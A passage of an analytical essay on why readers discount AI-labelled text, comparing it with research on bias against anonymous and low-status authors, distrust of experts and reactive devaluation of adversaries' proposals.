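People can accept a theorem without understanding why it is true. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who responded to the release, insisted that the goal must be human understanding. In October, theHigherGeometer passed on a comment that most of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. The commenter added that someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it, and wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Readers who gave up on those papers may have been put off by the exposition, which an author can fix, rather than by the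 label.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, because they think a badly done effort would probably cause lasting damage.

In December OpenAI posted six papers arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples. To rely on this broader result, a reader has to read the argument in the papers or find out whether the Lean proof covers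 it.

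## How anonymous and low-status authors have been treated

People dismissed texts because of their authors long before AI. A paper by Lord Rayleigh, the British physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1904, once reached a committee without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, but decided it had merit after learning who had written it. The sociologist Robert Merton retold the story in a 1968 article on the Matthew effect, his term for eminent scientists getting too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little.

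Later experiments mostly support Merton. A famous name makes people somewhat more willing to read a paper and much more likely to approve of it. An unknown name clearly makes people judge a paper more harshly, but any effect on whether they agree to read it was too small for the best experiment to detect.

### Internet proposals with a name missing

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, describe their study as a large-scale version of Rayleigh's mishap. They studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body of engineers and computer scientists that writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit a proposal. In the early 2000s, about 80 new or revised proposals arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, and an email to members announced each one. When submissions piled up before a meeting, the clerks often replaced some of the authors'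 names in these emails with "et al." Readers could still find every name on the proposal's first page, but only after opening it.

The study covers 3,719 proposals from individuals between 2000 and 2003, each with two to five authors. Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job a little like editing a journal. In 127 cases the email left out a chair's name. Their simplest analysis implies these publication rates:

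| Authors | Names in the email | "Et al." in the email |
|---|---|---|
| No chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| At least one chair | 15.5% | 3.9% (chair's name hidden) |

Proposals sent in the rush before a meeting did badly whoever wrote them, so the fall in the chairs' rate alone would exaggerate the value of a name. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore subtracted the fall for everyone else:

(15.5 − 3.9) − (5.5 − 0.5) = 6.6 points.

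That is about two-thirds of the chairs' 10-point advantage. The published article, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), raises the estimate to as much as three-quarters.

The subtraction assumes that the rush lowered everyone's chances by the same number of points. But the rate for proposals without a chair could fall by at most 5.5 points. It fell by 91%, and the chairs' rate fell by 75%, so in proportional terms a missing name did not hurt chairs more than others. This objection is weaker against a second analysis, which measured status by authors' earlier IETF publications and allowed for changes over time. In that analysis, "et al." by itself lowered a proposal's chances much less, and names still accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. When both measures were included in one analysis, hiding an author's publication record still mattered, but hiding a chair made practically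 no difference. IETF members may have cared more about a track record than a title, although the two go together so often that the data can't separate them well.

Nobody recorded who opened each proposal, so the evidence of skipping is indirect. Members discussed a chair's proposal on fewer email lists when the announcement omitted the chair's name. Since the name was only a click away, many members had probably decided whether to read the proposal from the email alone. Names made no difference to another 1,326 proposals that working groups had in effect commissioned. The IETF published 47% of those, and members had good reason to read them whoever wrote them.

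Simcoe and Waguespack also tested whether it made sense for members to rely on names. If members had favoured chairs, the chairs' published proposals should have been worse than other people's. But later IETF documents cited the chairs' proposals more often, and patents cited them about as often as other people's. The results for citations in academic articles were mixed. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that members could learn something about quality from names. An average can still hide favouritism, because a few outstanding proposals from chairs could offset several weak ones that the IETF published only because of who wrote them.

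### Which papers reviewers ask for

Academic reviewers leave a better record of what they choose to read. At many computer science conferences, they go through a list of submissions and "bid" for the ones they would like to review. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers for a 2017 conference on web search and data mining into two groups and let only one group see who the authors were.

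Reviewers who saw authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, and those who didn't bid for 24.9. Reviewers who saw names also leaned towards papers from top companies (odds of a bid 1.17 times as high) and top universities (1.13 times). Famous authors had no significant advantage in the bidding. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, the longer account, reports that the main bidding page showed authors' names but not their institutions, so reviewers must have recognised the authors or clicked for details.

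The preference for prestige was smaller than the odds suggest. A reviewer who bids on 20 of about 500 papers has a 4% chance of bidding on any given paper, and multiplying the odds by 1.17 raises that to about 4.6%. The overall drop in bidding was bigger, from roughly 5% of papers to 4%. Names may have helped reviewers settle on a few papers and stop looking, but the experiment didn't test this.

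*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a paper co-written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. For the experiment, a finance journal invited 3,299 academics to review the paper, showing them the title and abstract with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Of the 2,611 who replied, 38.5% agreed to review it when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's.

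Smith's advantage over no name was significant, but Inoua's 2.2-point disadvantage could easily be chance (p = 0.32). This is likely because few papers come from Nobel laureates, so someone whose invitation names no author probably imagines an ordinary one. Learning that the author is little known then doesn't change much. An AI label can contradict what a reader would have assumed, so it may put readers off more than a little-known name does.

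### Verdicts on the same paper

For the verdicts, the cleanest comparison in Huber and colleagues' experiment is among people who accepted an invitation without a name. They learned who the author was, if at all, only from the manuscript. Their 313 reports contained these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
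| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

These gaps are far larger than those at the invitation stage, even though reviewers now had the whole paper to judge. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name were less inclined than those who saw no name to agree that the information was new, that the data supported the conclusions and even that the figures were appropriate. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, an expert who has the full argument should have little further use for the author's name. An author's reputation may be fair evidence about work that a reviewer can't check, but these reviewers could judge the figures by looking at them.

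Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything that person does, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm it. They used only one paper in one field and told reviewers that their reports would be part of a study. They also note that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial prejudice might have contributed. The experiment had no weaker version of the paper for comparison, so it can't show whether reviewers skipped the paper's arguments or read them and gave them less weight.

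Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua recommended rejection 51.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for those who learned the name later. Huber and colleagues attribute this to self-selection, as people who look down on unknown authors may have declined. But naming Inoua reduced the share of replies accepting the invitation by only about 7%, from 30.7% to 28.5%. Even if everyone who dropped out would have recommended rejection, the rejection rate would have fallen only to about 63%. Either the name also attracted reviewers who would otherwise have declined, such as those who like to help young researchers, or the difference is partly luck (p = 0.03).

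The same could happen with AI labels. People who choose to open a labelled article may judge it less harshly than people assigned to read it. Experiments with assigned reading would then overstate how much voluntary readers discount a labelled text.

### Other evidence from peer review

Tomkins and colleagues also found that names affected reviewers' verdicts. The odds of a favourable review were 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies, 1.63 times as high for those by famous authors and 1.58 times as high for those from top universities. These increases would raise a 30% chance of a favourable review to about 47%, 41% and 40% respectively.

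Those figures are less reliable than Huber and colleagues' because they compare different papers. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality using scores from reviewers who couldn't see authors' names, but two such reviewers' scores for the same paper were only loosely correlated (0.38). If famous authors write better papers, such a rough adjustment would leave some of the difference in quality looking like bias. Reviewers who saw names may also have bid to review papers because they admired the authors. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows that letting reviewers see names while bidding can increase the risk of finding bias where there is none.

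Other experiments mostly found that fame helps authors, but their results differ on how far this advantage extends to lower-status authors. Kanu Okike and colleagues sent an invented paper to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal, crediting it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. According to Tomkins and colleagues, 119 people reviewed it, and those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. In Rebecca Blank's 1991 experiment with 1,498 economics papers, showing names helped authors from mid-ranked institutions but made no significant difference to those from institutions at the top or the bottom.

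Authors' names seem to have less effect when reviewers see them only after reviewing the paper. At a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, reviewers learned who the authors were after submitting a review, and could then change it. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, examined 451 reviews, leaving out those that other reviewers' opinions might have influenced. Reviewers changed only 7.1% of the scores, and the changes were almost unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers who already knew who the authors were changed their scores about as often as those who didn't, so the names probably didn't cause most of the changes.

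People may dislike revising a judgment they have just submitted. Still, as in Gilardi and colleagues' study, a late disclosure did little to lower readers' opinion of the text. Putting an AI label at the end of an article might therefore help readers judge the argument more fairly, but it would also take up the time of those who would have preferred not to read an AI-made article.

### Published articles sent back under unknown names

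The best-known experiment on low-status authors is hard to interpret. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci (1982) took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and sent each back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the original names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which left nine for review. The journals rejected eight of those, often for "serious methodological flaws".

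Low status is one explanation, but chance is another. Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under the original names, and the journals rejected about 80% of what they received. If acceptance were a lottery at that rate, the probability of at least eight rejections out of nine would be

0.8⁹ + 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 44%.

A paper that has been accepted once should have a better chance than that the second time, but perhaps not much better. When a machine-learning conference sent some submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that only 38–64% of accepted papers would be accepted again. At a 50% chance of acceptance, the probability of eight or more rejections out of nine falls to about 2%. The case for bias therefore depends on how consistently psychology journals judged papers around 1980, which the resubmission experiment didn't measure.

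More recent evidence also suggests that reviewing is inconsistent. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, in which only 40% of the top-rated papers were the same with and without names. Reviewers who saw names favoured senior co-authors, but part of the disagreement was noise. Peters and Ceci's reviewers also read the articles at least 18 months after publication, when the findings may have seemed less fresh, although the complaints were often about method. Peters and Ceci's result is consistent with Huber and colleagues' but adds little to it, because only Huber and colleagues had a comparison group.

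### Status that authors did not earn

An author's sex or nationality can lower their standing without showing anything about their past work. In 1968 Philip Goldberg gave women the same articles under the name "John T. McKay" or "Joan T. McKay", and they tended to rate John's more highly. Swim, Maruyama and colleagues (1989), in *Joan McKay versus John McKay*, pooled the results of many repeat experiments and found a negligible average difference between the ratings of male and female authors, even after allowing for the readers' sex and the year of publication.

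The individual results varied by more than chance would explain, so a negligible average doesn't rule out real prejudice in some settings. In Goldberg's experiment, the differences seemed larger for articles about law and city planning, which were then mostly male fields. Tomkins and colleagues found that papers with a female author had 0.78 times the odds of a favourable review. This difference was not significant in their data, but the overall disadvantage was significant when they combined their result with earlier peer-review studies. A single famous experiment can therefore misrepresent the average, which can itself hide differences between fields. Both problems apply to experiments on AI labels, which differ just as much in subject and readers.

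A text's country of origin can affect how useful it seems more than how sound it seems. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people rated research abstracts twice, once with a rich country as the source and once with a poor one. Naming the rich country raised the rating for strength of evidence by 1.35 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger, up to 4.5 points, for relevance and willingness to recommend the abstract to a colleague. The researchers encouraged quick judgments by telling participants that it was a speed-reading survey, so a careful reader might respond less to the country.

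In Wang and colleagues' study, an AI label likewise lowered readers' interest in basic income without detectably changing their support for it, suggesting that readers can accept what a text says and still decide it isn't for them.

### Authors who withhold their names

The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' study preferred a paper with no name on it to one with an unknown name, but they had no reason to think that the author was hiding anything, because in blind review the journal removes the names. Readers may be more suspicious when a writer could have signed a text and chose not to.

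Two experiments outside peer review fit that idea. Stephen Rains (2007) found that people working together in online groups thought an anonymous member less credible and less persuasive than a named one. Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson (2009) found that readers thought news stories less credible when they relied on unnamed sources. A reporter and an editor presumably knew who those sources were, so readers were discounting people whom someone else had vouched for.

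Choosing to be anonymous doesn't always hurt an author. Shah cites a study of journals from IOP Publishing, a scientific publisher, that let authors decide whether reviewers would see their names. Authors hid their names on 22% of papers. Prestigious authors did so less often, but still in substantial numbers. The policy raised the acceptance rate for low-prestige authors' papers by 5.6%. Reviewers who saw no name couldn't conclude that the author was unknown, because some well-known authors had hidden their names too.

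The same reasoning applies to disclosing AI use. If only careless writers used AI, a label would be good evidence of carelessness. The label becomes weaker evidence as careful writers increasingly use AI and disclose it.

### What readers learn from a source they distrust

People can learn a text's content even when they distrust its author. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and attributed them to either a trusted or a distrusted source. They credited an article on atomic submarines, for example, to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students who distrusted the source changed their opinions less than those who trusted it but learned about as many facts, so they discounted the text without skipping it.

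When Hovland and Weiss tested the students again some weeks later, the difference in opinion had faded. Those who had read a trusted source had moved back towards their old views, and those who had read a distrusted one had moved closer to the article's position. The usual explanation is that people stop connecting what they remember with where they read it.

If the same happens with AI labels, an experiment that asks for opinions straight after reading will overstate how long the discount lasts. Labels would then do less lasting harm to sound arguments, but also give readers less lasting protection from false claims. Readers who skipped the text would be unaffected because they have no facts to remember. Skipping could therefore matter more than discounting in the long run, even if both initially reduce persuasion by the same amount.

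### Anonymity, low status and machine authorship

An anonymous author may be an expert and often answers to somebody. In blind review, the editor knows who wrote the paper and can demand corrections. A newspaper's unnamed source answers to a reporter, who signs the story. Raw AI output from an unknown account may have nobody who answers for it, so treating it like anonymous writing is too generous. Treating AI-assisted text that way is too harsh if a person has checked it and put their name to it, because readers then know more about who is responsible than they do with an anonymous essay.

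Some status is earned, like a record of published proposals, and some is inherited, like nationality. IETF members who looked for experienced authors were using information that seems to have predicted quality. A reader who marks down an abstract because it comes from a poor country is using much less informative evidence. An AI label gives some information about how a text was produced, but the same label applies whether the model was old or current, and whether the text came from a one-line prompt or a week of revision.

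Inoua could become better known by writing more good papers. An author whose work is labelled only "AI" shares a reputation with everyone else who uses AI, and can do little to improve it. Careless users lower the standing of careful ones without being penalised. If the label named the person responsible and the model, readers could keep a more useful record of past work.

The supply of text is also different. The IETF's weekly proposals came to about 1,840 pages, already too much for members to read without some way of choosing. Only so many engineers can write a standard, but a model can produce as many pages as somebody will pay for. A reader with time for 20 texts a week has to skip 75% of them if 80 arrive and 97.5% if 800 arrive, even if the average quality stays the same. Some of that skipping will depend on what people can see before they open a text, such as the author, the publisher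 or the label. Names mattered at the IETF for the proposals that nobody had to read, so labels will probably matter more as the volume of text grows.

### The effects stage by stage

This table sets the older results beside the closest results for AI labels.

| Stage | Anonymous and low-status authors | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | In Huber and colleagues, 28.5% agreed to review a novice's paper, 30.7% one with no name and 38.5% a laureate's | In Zoizner and colleagues, people were 10 points less likely to choose a post with an AI byline than one with a human byline |
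| Attending | Hovland and Weiss's students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones | Abel and Johnson's readers spent about 2% less time on a labelled story, well within chance |
| Weighing | Petty and colleagues' students relied mainly on the source when the plan would not affect them, and on the arguments when it would | The gap between strong and weak advice hardly changed in Karabelnicoff and Madsen, but the gap between true and false posts disappeared in the Chinese experiment |
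| Changing one's mind | In Huber and colleagues, 65.4% recommended rejecting a novice's paper, 48.2% one with no name and 22.6% a laureate's | In Gallegos and colleagues, opinions moved 9.4 points with an AI label or no label, and 10.7 with a human expert |
| Passing it on | *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* reports ratings up to 4.5 points out of 100 higher for relevance and recommendation when the source was a rich country | In Gallegos and colleagues, willingness to share was 43.9 out of 100 with an AI label and 45.6 with no label, not a significant difference |

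The two figures for opening a text can't be compared directly, because academics could decline Huber and colleagues' invitation to review a paper, and most did, while Zoizner and colleagues' respondents had to pick a post. Reviewing a paper also takes hours, whereas choosing a post in a survey takes a moment. The bidding results are odds ratios, so they would need to be converted before being compared with either figure, since both are differences in percentage points.

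The verdicts and the changes of opinion are even less comparable. A reviewer recommends rejection when a paper falls below some threshold, so a modest drop in reviewers' opinions can change many verdicts. If their opinions of the paper follow a bell curve, lowering all of them by about 0.44 standard deviations would raise rejections from 48% to 65%. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people moved along a scale of support for a policy, which has no such threshold. Both results could be expressed in standard deviations, but a reviewer's opinion of a paper would still be different from a citizen's opinion of a policy.

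Some of the largest gaps in the older research also reflect favour towards famous authors rather than prejudice against unknown ones. Comparing the gap between Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Inoua, a novice, with the gap between an AI label and no label would therefore make prejudice against unknown people look much worse than prejudice against machines. The fairer match for an AI label is a novice's name against no name. The novice's name lowered acceptance of review invitations by 2.2 percentage points and raised rejections by 17 points. Even then, one group of readers is finance researchers and the other is the general public. An experiment could avoid most of these problems by offering people the same text under an unknown name, an AI label or no name, and letting them decline to read it.

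## Distrust of experts and of opponents

People dismiss authors for having too much standing as well as too little. Some distrust experts in general, and many distrust anything the other side of a dispute says. Critics of "AI;DR" tend to compare it with distrust of experts, but distrust of opponents explains some reactions better.

### What Hofstadter meant

The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote the classic account of the idea in *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life* (1963), after the McCarthy years and the two presidential election defeats of Adlai Stevenson, who had a bookish reputation. Hofstadter described a "resentment and suspicion of the life of the mind" and of the people who stand for it. He found this attitude in evangelical religion, business, progressive education and populist politics.

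In 1991 the sociologist Daniel Rigney distinguished three types of anti-intellectualism, which he describes again in *Anti-Intellectualism in 21st-Century America* (Rigney, 2015). Anti-rationalism is hostility to critical reasoning, often from fear that it will undermine religious or moral certainties. Anti-elitism is resentment of educated people who claim to know better. Unreflective instrumentalism is impatience with any thinking that has no quick benefit, usually a financial one.

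Some dismissals of AI text come close to anti-rationalism. One motive that TALK2CLAUDE lists is the belief that only thoughts from a human brain deserve consideration. A reader who believes this would reject a sound argument without looking for a flaw. Rigney writes that anti-rationalists tend to see intellect as cold and passionless, and people say much the same of machines. But the usual complaint about AI text is that nobody did any thinking, which makes sense as a complaint only if thinking has value.

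Anti-elitism doesn't explain these dismissals well. Sarkar accuses people who shame AI users of protecting the position of educated professionals, while an anti-elitist resents that position. Some people may have the first motive and others the second, but one person is unlikely to have both when reacting to one text. Some dismissals do express anger at powerful people, namely the owners of AI companies. Rigney observes that American conservatives often separate a cultural elite of professors, journalists and Hollywood from an economic elite of the very rich, and that the rich largely escape populist anger. People who are angry at AI companies direct their anger at the economic elite instead.

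Some users of AI are more instrumentalist than their critics. They have a model write an essay because they think only the finished product counts. After OpenAI's release, the mathematician Nicholas Williams insisted that the goal must be human understanding, which instrumentalists undervalue. Readers who skip labelled text to save time are being practical, but they may spend that time on a better essay.

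### Measuring the attitude

Hofstadter's description is too broad for a questionnaire, so political scientists mostly measure generalised distrust instead, by asking people how much they trust various kinds of expert.

Merkley and Loewen, in *Anti-intellectualism and the Mass Public's Response to the Covid-19 Pandemic*, argue that the definition of anti-intellectualism shouldn't include a cause such as populism or conservatism. Populists have sometimes welcomed experts. In the American Progressive Era, for example, they saw a professional civil service as a cure for corrupt party machines. In this account, anti-intellectuals share a mistrust of a wide range of experts. Someone who distrusts economists but trusts doctors and physicists isn't anti-intellectual by this definition, and neither is someone who distrusts only ChatGPT.

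Matthew Motta examined distrust of experts in a 2018 study using more than 40 years of American survey data. His summary in Good Authority, *Republicans are increasingly antagonistic toward experts. Here's why that matters*, links this distrust to refusal to acknowledge human-caused climate change and to support for politicians such as Donald Trump. The distrust has grown since the mid-1990s, mainly among conservatives. A Scientific American article based on nearly eight decades of opinion data estimates that almost a third of Americans have held this attitude at any time in recent decades, while Eric Merkley, writing in Good Authority early in the COVID-19 pandemic, put the share of people who don't trust experts at 20–25%. Trust is a matter of degree, so any such estimate depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

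### Telling people what experts agree on

Surveys like these show which opinions go together. In *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus*, Merkley (2020) added an experiment to see how people who distrust experts respond to experts' views. He asked 3,614 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, how much they trusted groups such as doctors, economists and financial experts. He then told half of them what experts agree on about climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and water fluoridation. Afterward, everyone rated their support for the experts' positions.

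Among people with little distrust of experts, those who read about the consensus were 6 points more supportive than those who didn't. Among people who strongly distrust experts, those who read about it were 9 points less supportive, so the information seems to have increased their opposition.

Merkley also had some participants first read a news report of a populist campaign speech, while others read a non-political story. The report attributed the same speech either to a politician from the reader's own side (Donald Trump for Republicans, Bernie Sanders for Democrats and independents) or to the independent senator Angus King. Distrust of experts predicted resistance to the consensus twice as strongly among participants who had read the populist report. A reader's response to a source can therefore depend partly on what they have just read about sources of that kind. Something similar could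 happen on a forum where many comments complain about AI slop, though Merkley's experiment did not involve AI.

These participants learned what experts believed but not why, so anyone who distrusted the experts had no other reason to accept the consensus. An AI-written article usually gives reasons that a reader could weigh regardless of who wrote them. Merkley's experiment is therefore a good model for how readers treat an unsupported claim from a chatbot, but a poor one for how they treat an argument.

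### Masks and headlines in Canada

Merkley and Loewen surveyed 27,615 Canadians in 11 waves between March and July 2020. They asked how much people trusted doctors, scientists, economists, professors, "experts" and the Public Health Agency of Canada, with five possible answers from "trust a lot" to "distrust a lot". They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest distrust. The average was 0.36, and only a tenth of people scored above 0.59.

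Masks were a useful test because the experts changed their advice. Canadian health officials at first advised the public against masks, acknowledged in early April that masks could help, and recommended them on 20 May. In the second week of April, distrust of experts had no significant relationship with wearing a mask. By early July, the estimated share of people wearing masks had risen from 21% to 81% among the most trusting, but only to 46% among people more distrustful than 95% of the sample. These estimates adjust for education, ideology and many other factors.

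Comparing different people at different times could mislead, so Merkley and Loewen also questioned 4,910 people twice. Between the two interviews, mask-wearing rose by 22.8 points among the most trusting people and by 6.8 points among people with high distrust. The researchers couldn't assign anyone to distrust experts, so some closely related trait might explain the difference. But the difference probably didn't arise because people first rejected masks and then turned against the experts, since the two groups wore masks at almost the same rate at the first interview.

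Two conjoint experiments then used pairs of invented news articles to test what people would choose to read. People with the most trust in experts were 27 points more likely to choose a story about COVID-19 than an unrelated one. In the second experiment, they were 7 points more likely to choose a story when its headline featured an expert. Both preferences weakened as distrust rose, and the preference for expert headlines disappeared by the middle of the distrust scale. The evidence for that last pattern is modest (p = 0.047).

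Merkley and Loewen found no sign that people who distrusted experts avoided news from them. Unlike other people, they just had no preference for it. But in Zoizner and colleagues' American experiment, an AI byline did put readers off. If distrust of experts worked the same way, expert headlines should have put off at least the people who distrusted experts most.

The contrast is only suggestive. All the Canadian headlines in the second experiment were on subjects where an expert was likely to appear in the article anyway, so readers who wanted to avoid experts had no clear alternative to choose. Few people scored near the top of the scale, so the estimates for them are imprecise. And a headline that mentions an expert is a weaker cue than a byline that credits a machine with the whole article.

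### What would satisfy the reader

Asking what would remove the objection is one way to compare the two habits. People give at least five reasons for dismissing AI text, and most have an obvious remedy.

| Objection to AI text | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Competence: the model may have made up the facts | A check by someone who knows the subject |
| Effort: nobody took any trouble over it | Signs that a person worked on it |
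| Sincerity: nobody holds the view it expresses | A person who does hold the view |
| Accountability: nobody will correct the mistakes | A named person who vouches for it and answers questions |
| Industry: the company behind the model behaves badly | Better conduct by the company |

An expert who writes and signs an article normally supplies competence, effort, sincerity and accountability. Readers who object that AI text lacks these qualities want what experts offer, unlike anti-intellectuals, who are put off by experts. TsviBT's essay defends expertise in this sense, as do many complaints from software reviewers, who wanted contributors to understand their own code.

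People who attack experts often concentrate on motives. *Anti-intellectualism amid the COVID-19 pandemic* used machine learning to sort hostile tweets about Anthony Fauci, the best-known American government scientist of the pandemic. The tweets set scientists against ordinary people, attacked scientists' knowledge or, most often, attacked scientists' motives. People who complain about AI slop more often suspect that nobody was paying attention than that someone clever is manipulating the public. A reader can therefore think a chatbot less biased than a human expert, as Lu and colleagues' participants did, and still dismiss its text as careless.

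In the German experiment on flu vaccination, naming the vaccination committee alongside ChatGPT did not detectably help, although it should have if readers wanted expertise. The note did not describe any checking, so participants may have assumed that the committee had left the work to ChatGPT. Or they may have objected to AI in medical advice no matter who supervised it, in which case their objection was not about competence or accountability.

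### Trust in experts and trust in AI text

In the same German experiment, which tests this more directly, the gap between the committee and ChatGPT was wider among people who trusted science more. If marking down AI text were a form of anti-intellectualism, people who distrusted science should have marked it down most.

That is only weak evidence against the charge, because some of the gap probably came from readers giving the committee extra credit. A cleaner test would compare the AI label with no label, measure trust across several kinds of expert as Merkley and Loewen did, and let people decline to read. The people most likely to decline should be those who distrust experts most if the motive is anti-intellectualism, and those who trust experts most if the motive is to defend expertise.

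The charge is most plausible for people who reject AI text because it agrees with the experts. Chatbots usually repeat the scientific consensus on vaccines, so someone who distrusts doctors has a reason to distrust the chatbot too. That may be why the AI label made Claude less persuasive to Ballot and colleagues' vaccine sceptics. But people can dislike one set of vaccines without distrusting experts in general, and Claude still weakened the sceptics' belief in a conspiracy theory. In Merkley's experiment, strong anti-intellectuals moved away from the experts' position. The two experiments measured different beliefs, but they also differed in that only Claude gave readers reasons.

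### A proposal from the other side

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger introduced the idea in 1988. In an early experiment, researchers told pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to cut their nuclear weapons drastically, and varied only who had supposedly proposed it.

| Supposed author of the plan | Respondents who thought it even-handed or good for the United States |
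|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

With the analysts as a rough baseline, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so most of the gap was a penalty for the adversary.

People can also value an offer less just because it has been made. Stanford students who wanted their university to sell its investments in apartheid South Africa rated possible compromise plans, including the one the university eventually adopted. They rated the plans higher while the plans were hypothetical than after the university announced its decision.

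*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) used real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated a plan written by their own government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought the other side had written it. Jewish hawks, who were political opponents of the dovish Israeli government, also thought a proposal from that government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side, but doves did not.

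A third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposes them. A phrase such as "phased withdrawal" might sound like a firm commitment from an ally and a delaying tactic from an enemy. Similarly, a reader might take "there are several factors to consider" as fair-minded from a colleague but as padding in a text labelled as AI-made. That reader has read the text closely enough to find fault with it rather than skipping it, so a study that recorded only reading time would miss the effect.

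Some devaluation of an adversary's proposals is reasonable. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, and Maoz and colleagues recognise that when people can't tell what a proposal is worth, an adversary's enthusiasm for it is some evidence that it favours the adversary. But it is a mistake to assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt one's own. For example, both sides could survive longer with fewer nuclear weapons.

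The effect also has limits. Anthony Fowler and William Howell found that American partisans adjusted their policy views towards positions taken by leaders of either party, and Hertz (2021) replicated the result. These partisans treated even an opposing leader's endorsement as information. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that arguments are no less persuasive when the reader's own party leader takes the opposite view. Brailey and Kelly repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the finding.

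### Whether readers treat AI as an opponent

The best evidence that readers treat AI as an opponent seems to come from Zoizner and colleagues' experiment, where people picked AI News about as rarely as the other party's outlet. But a Democrat, for example, may avoid Fox News because it is hostile and AI News because it is unknown. Every human outlet in the experiment was famous, so the results can't separate dislike of AI from reluctance to read an unknown outlet. Including an invented outlet with human reporters would have helped to separate them.

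Persuasion experiments suggest that readers don't generally react to AI as they would to an opponent. Gallegos and colleagues used nearly the same design as the arms-control survey, with a favoured source, no named source and a suspect one. Gorbachev's name lowered the plan's rating by 36 points against the baseline, but the AI label did not detectably reduce the persuasiveness of the policy messages. Lu and colleagues' participants were more receptive to opposing arguments from AI than from people with a view to promote. Reactive devaluation predicts the reverse if AI is the adversary. AI is less persuasive when it seems to take sides, as when people heard that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

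People sometimes treat an AI as an outsider when there is money or points to divide. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people negotiated in groups of three, with each player labelled as human or AI, although all of them were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than players with the human label. Others offered them less in opening proposals, and players with the human label more often made two-person deals with each other. They had no clear financial reason to do this, since deals with AI-labelled partners left them with at least as many points. The experiment shows discrimination against bargaining partners, but it does not show reactive devaluation, which would mean that people valued the same offer less when it came from an "AI".

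If readers devalue AI text because they see AI as an opponent, those who dislike AI should devalue it most. The evidence is mixed. Todasco and Cesare found this pattern for stories, but trust in AI did not remove the penalty for AI News in Zoizner and colleagues' experiment, or detectably change the penalty for ChatGPT in Germany.

The closest match is Xiaolei Wu's anecdote about people who played down the problems in their fields once OpenAI's model had solved them. The Stanford students did much the same when the university announced its plan. Many mathematicians had real grievances against OpenAI, so they had an adversary, unlike someone scrolling past an AI-written recipe. A sudden loss of interest in a problem that had occupied a field for decades deserves some suspicion, though a mathematician might honestly think less of a problem after seeing an easy solution.

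### Where the charge of anti-intellectualism fits

Anti-intellectualism is an attitude towards experts, and "AI;DR" is poor evidence of it. Someone who posts it under a chatbot's essay on inflation may happily read an economist on the same subject. If they refuse to read the economist too, they do fit the description, but their refusal to read the chatbot is little further evidence of it. Anti-intellectualism is wrong as a general explanation of why people dismiss AI text, and the German result hints that those who do may trust science more, not less.

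A narrower version of the charge is fairer. Rigney quotes Hofstadter's remark that critical thought, left free, will "reconsider, analyze, throw into question" anything at all. A scholar who calls a machine-checked proof worthless without looking at the theorem abandons that ideal while defending the people who are supposed to live up to it. This is an intellectual failing, but the scholar still respects experts.

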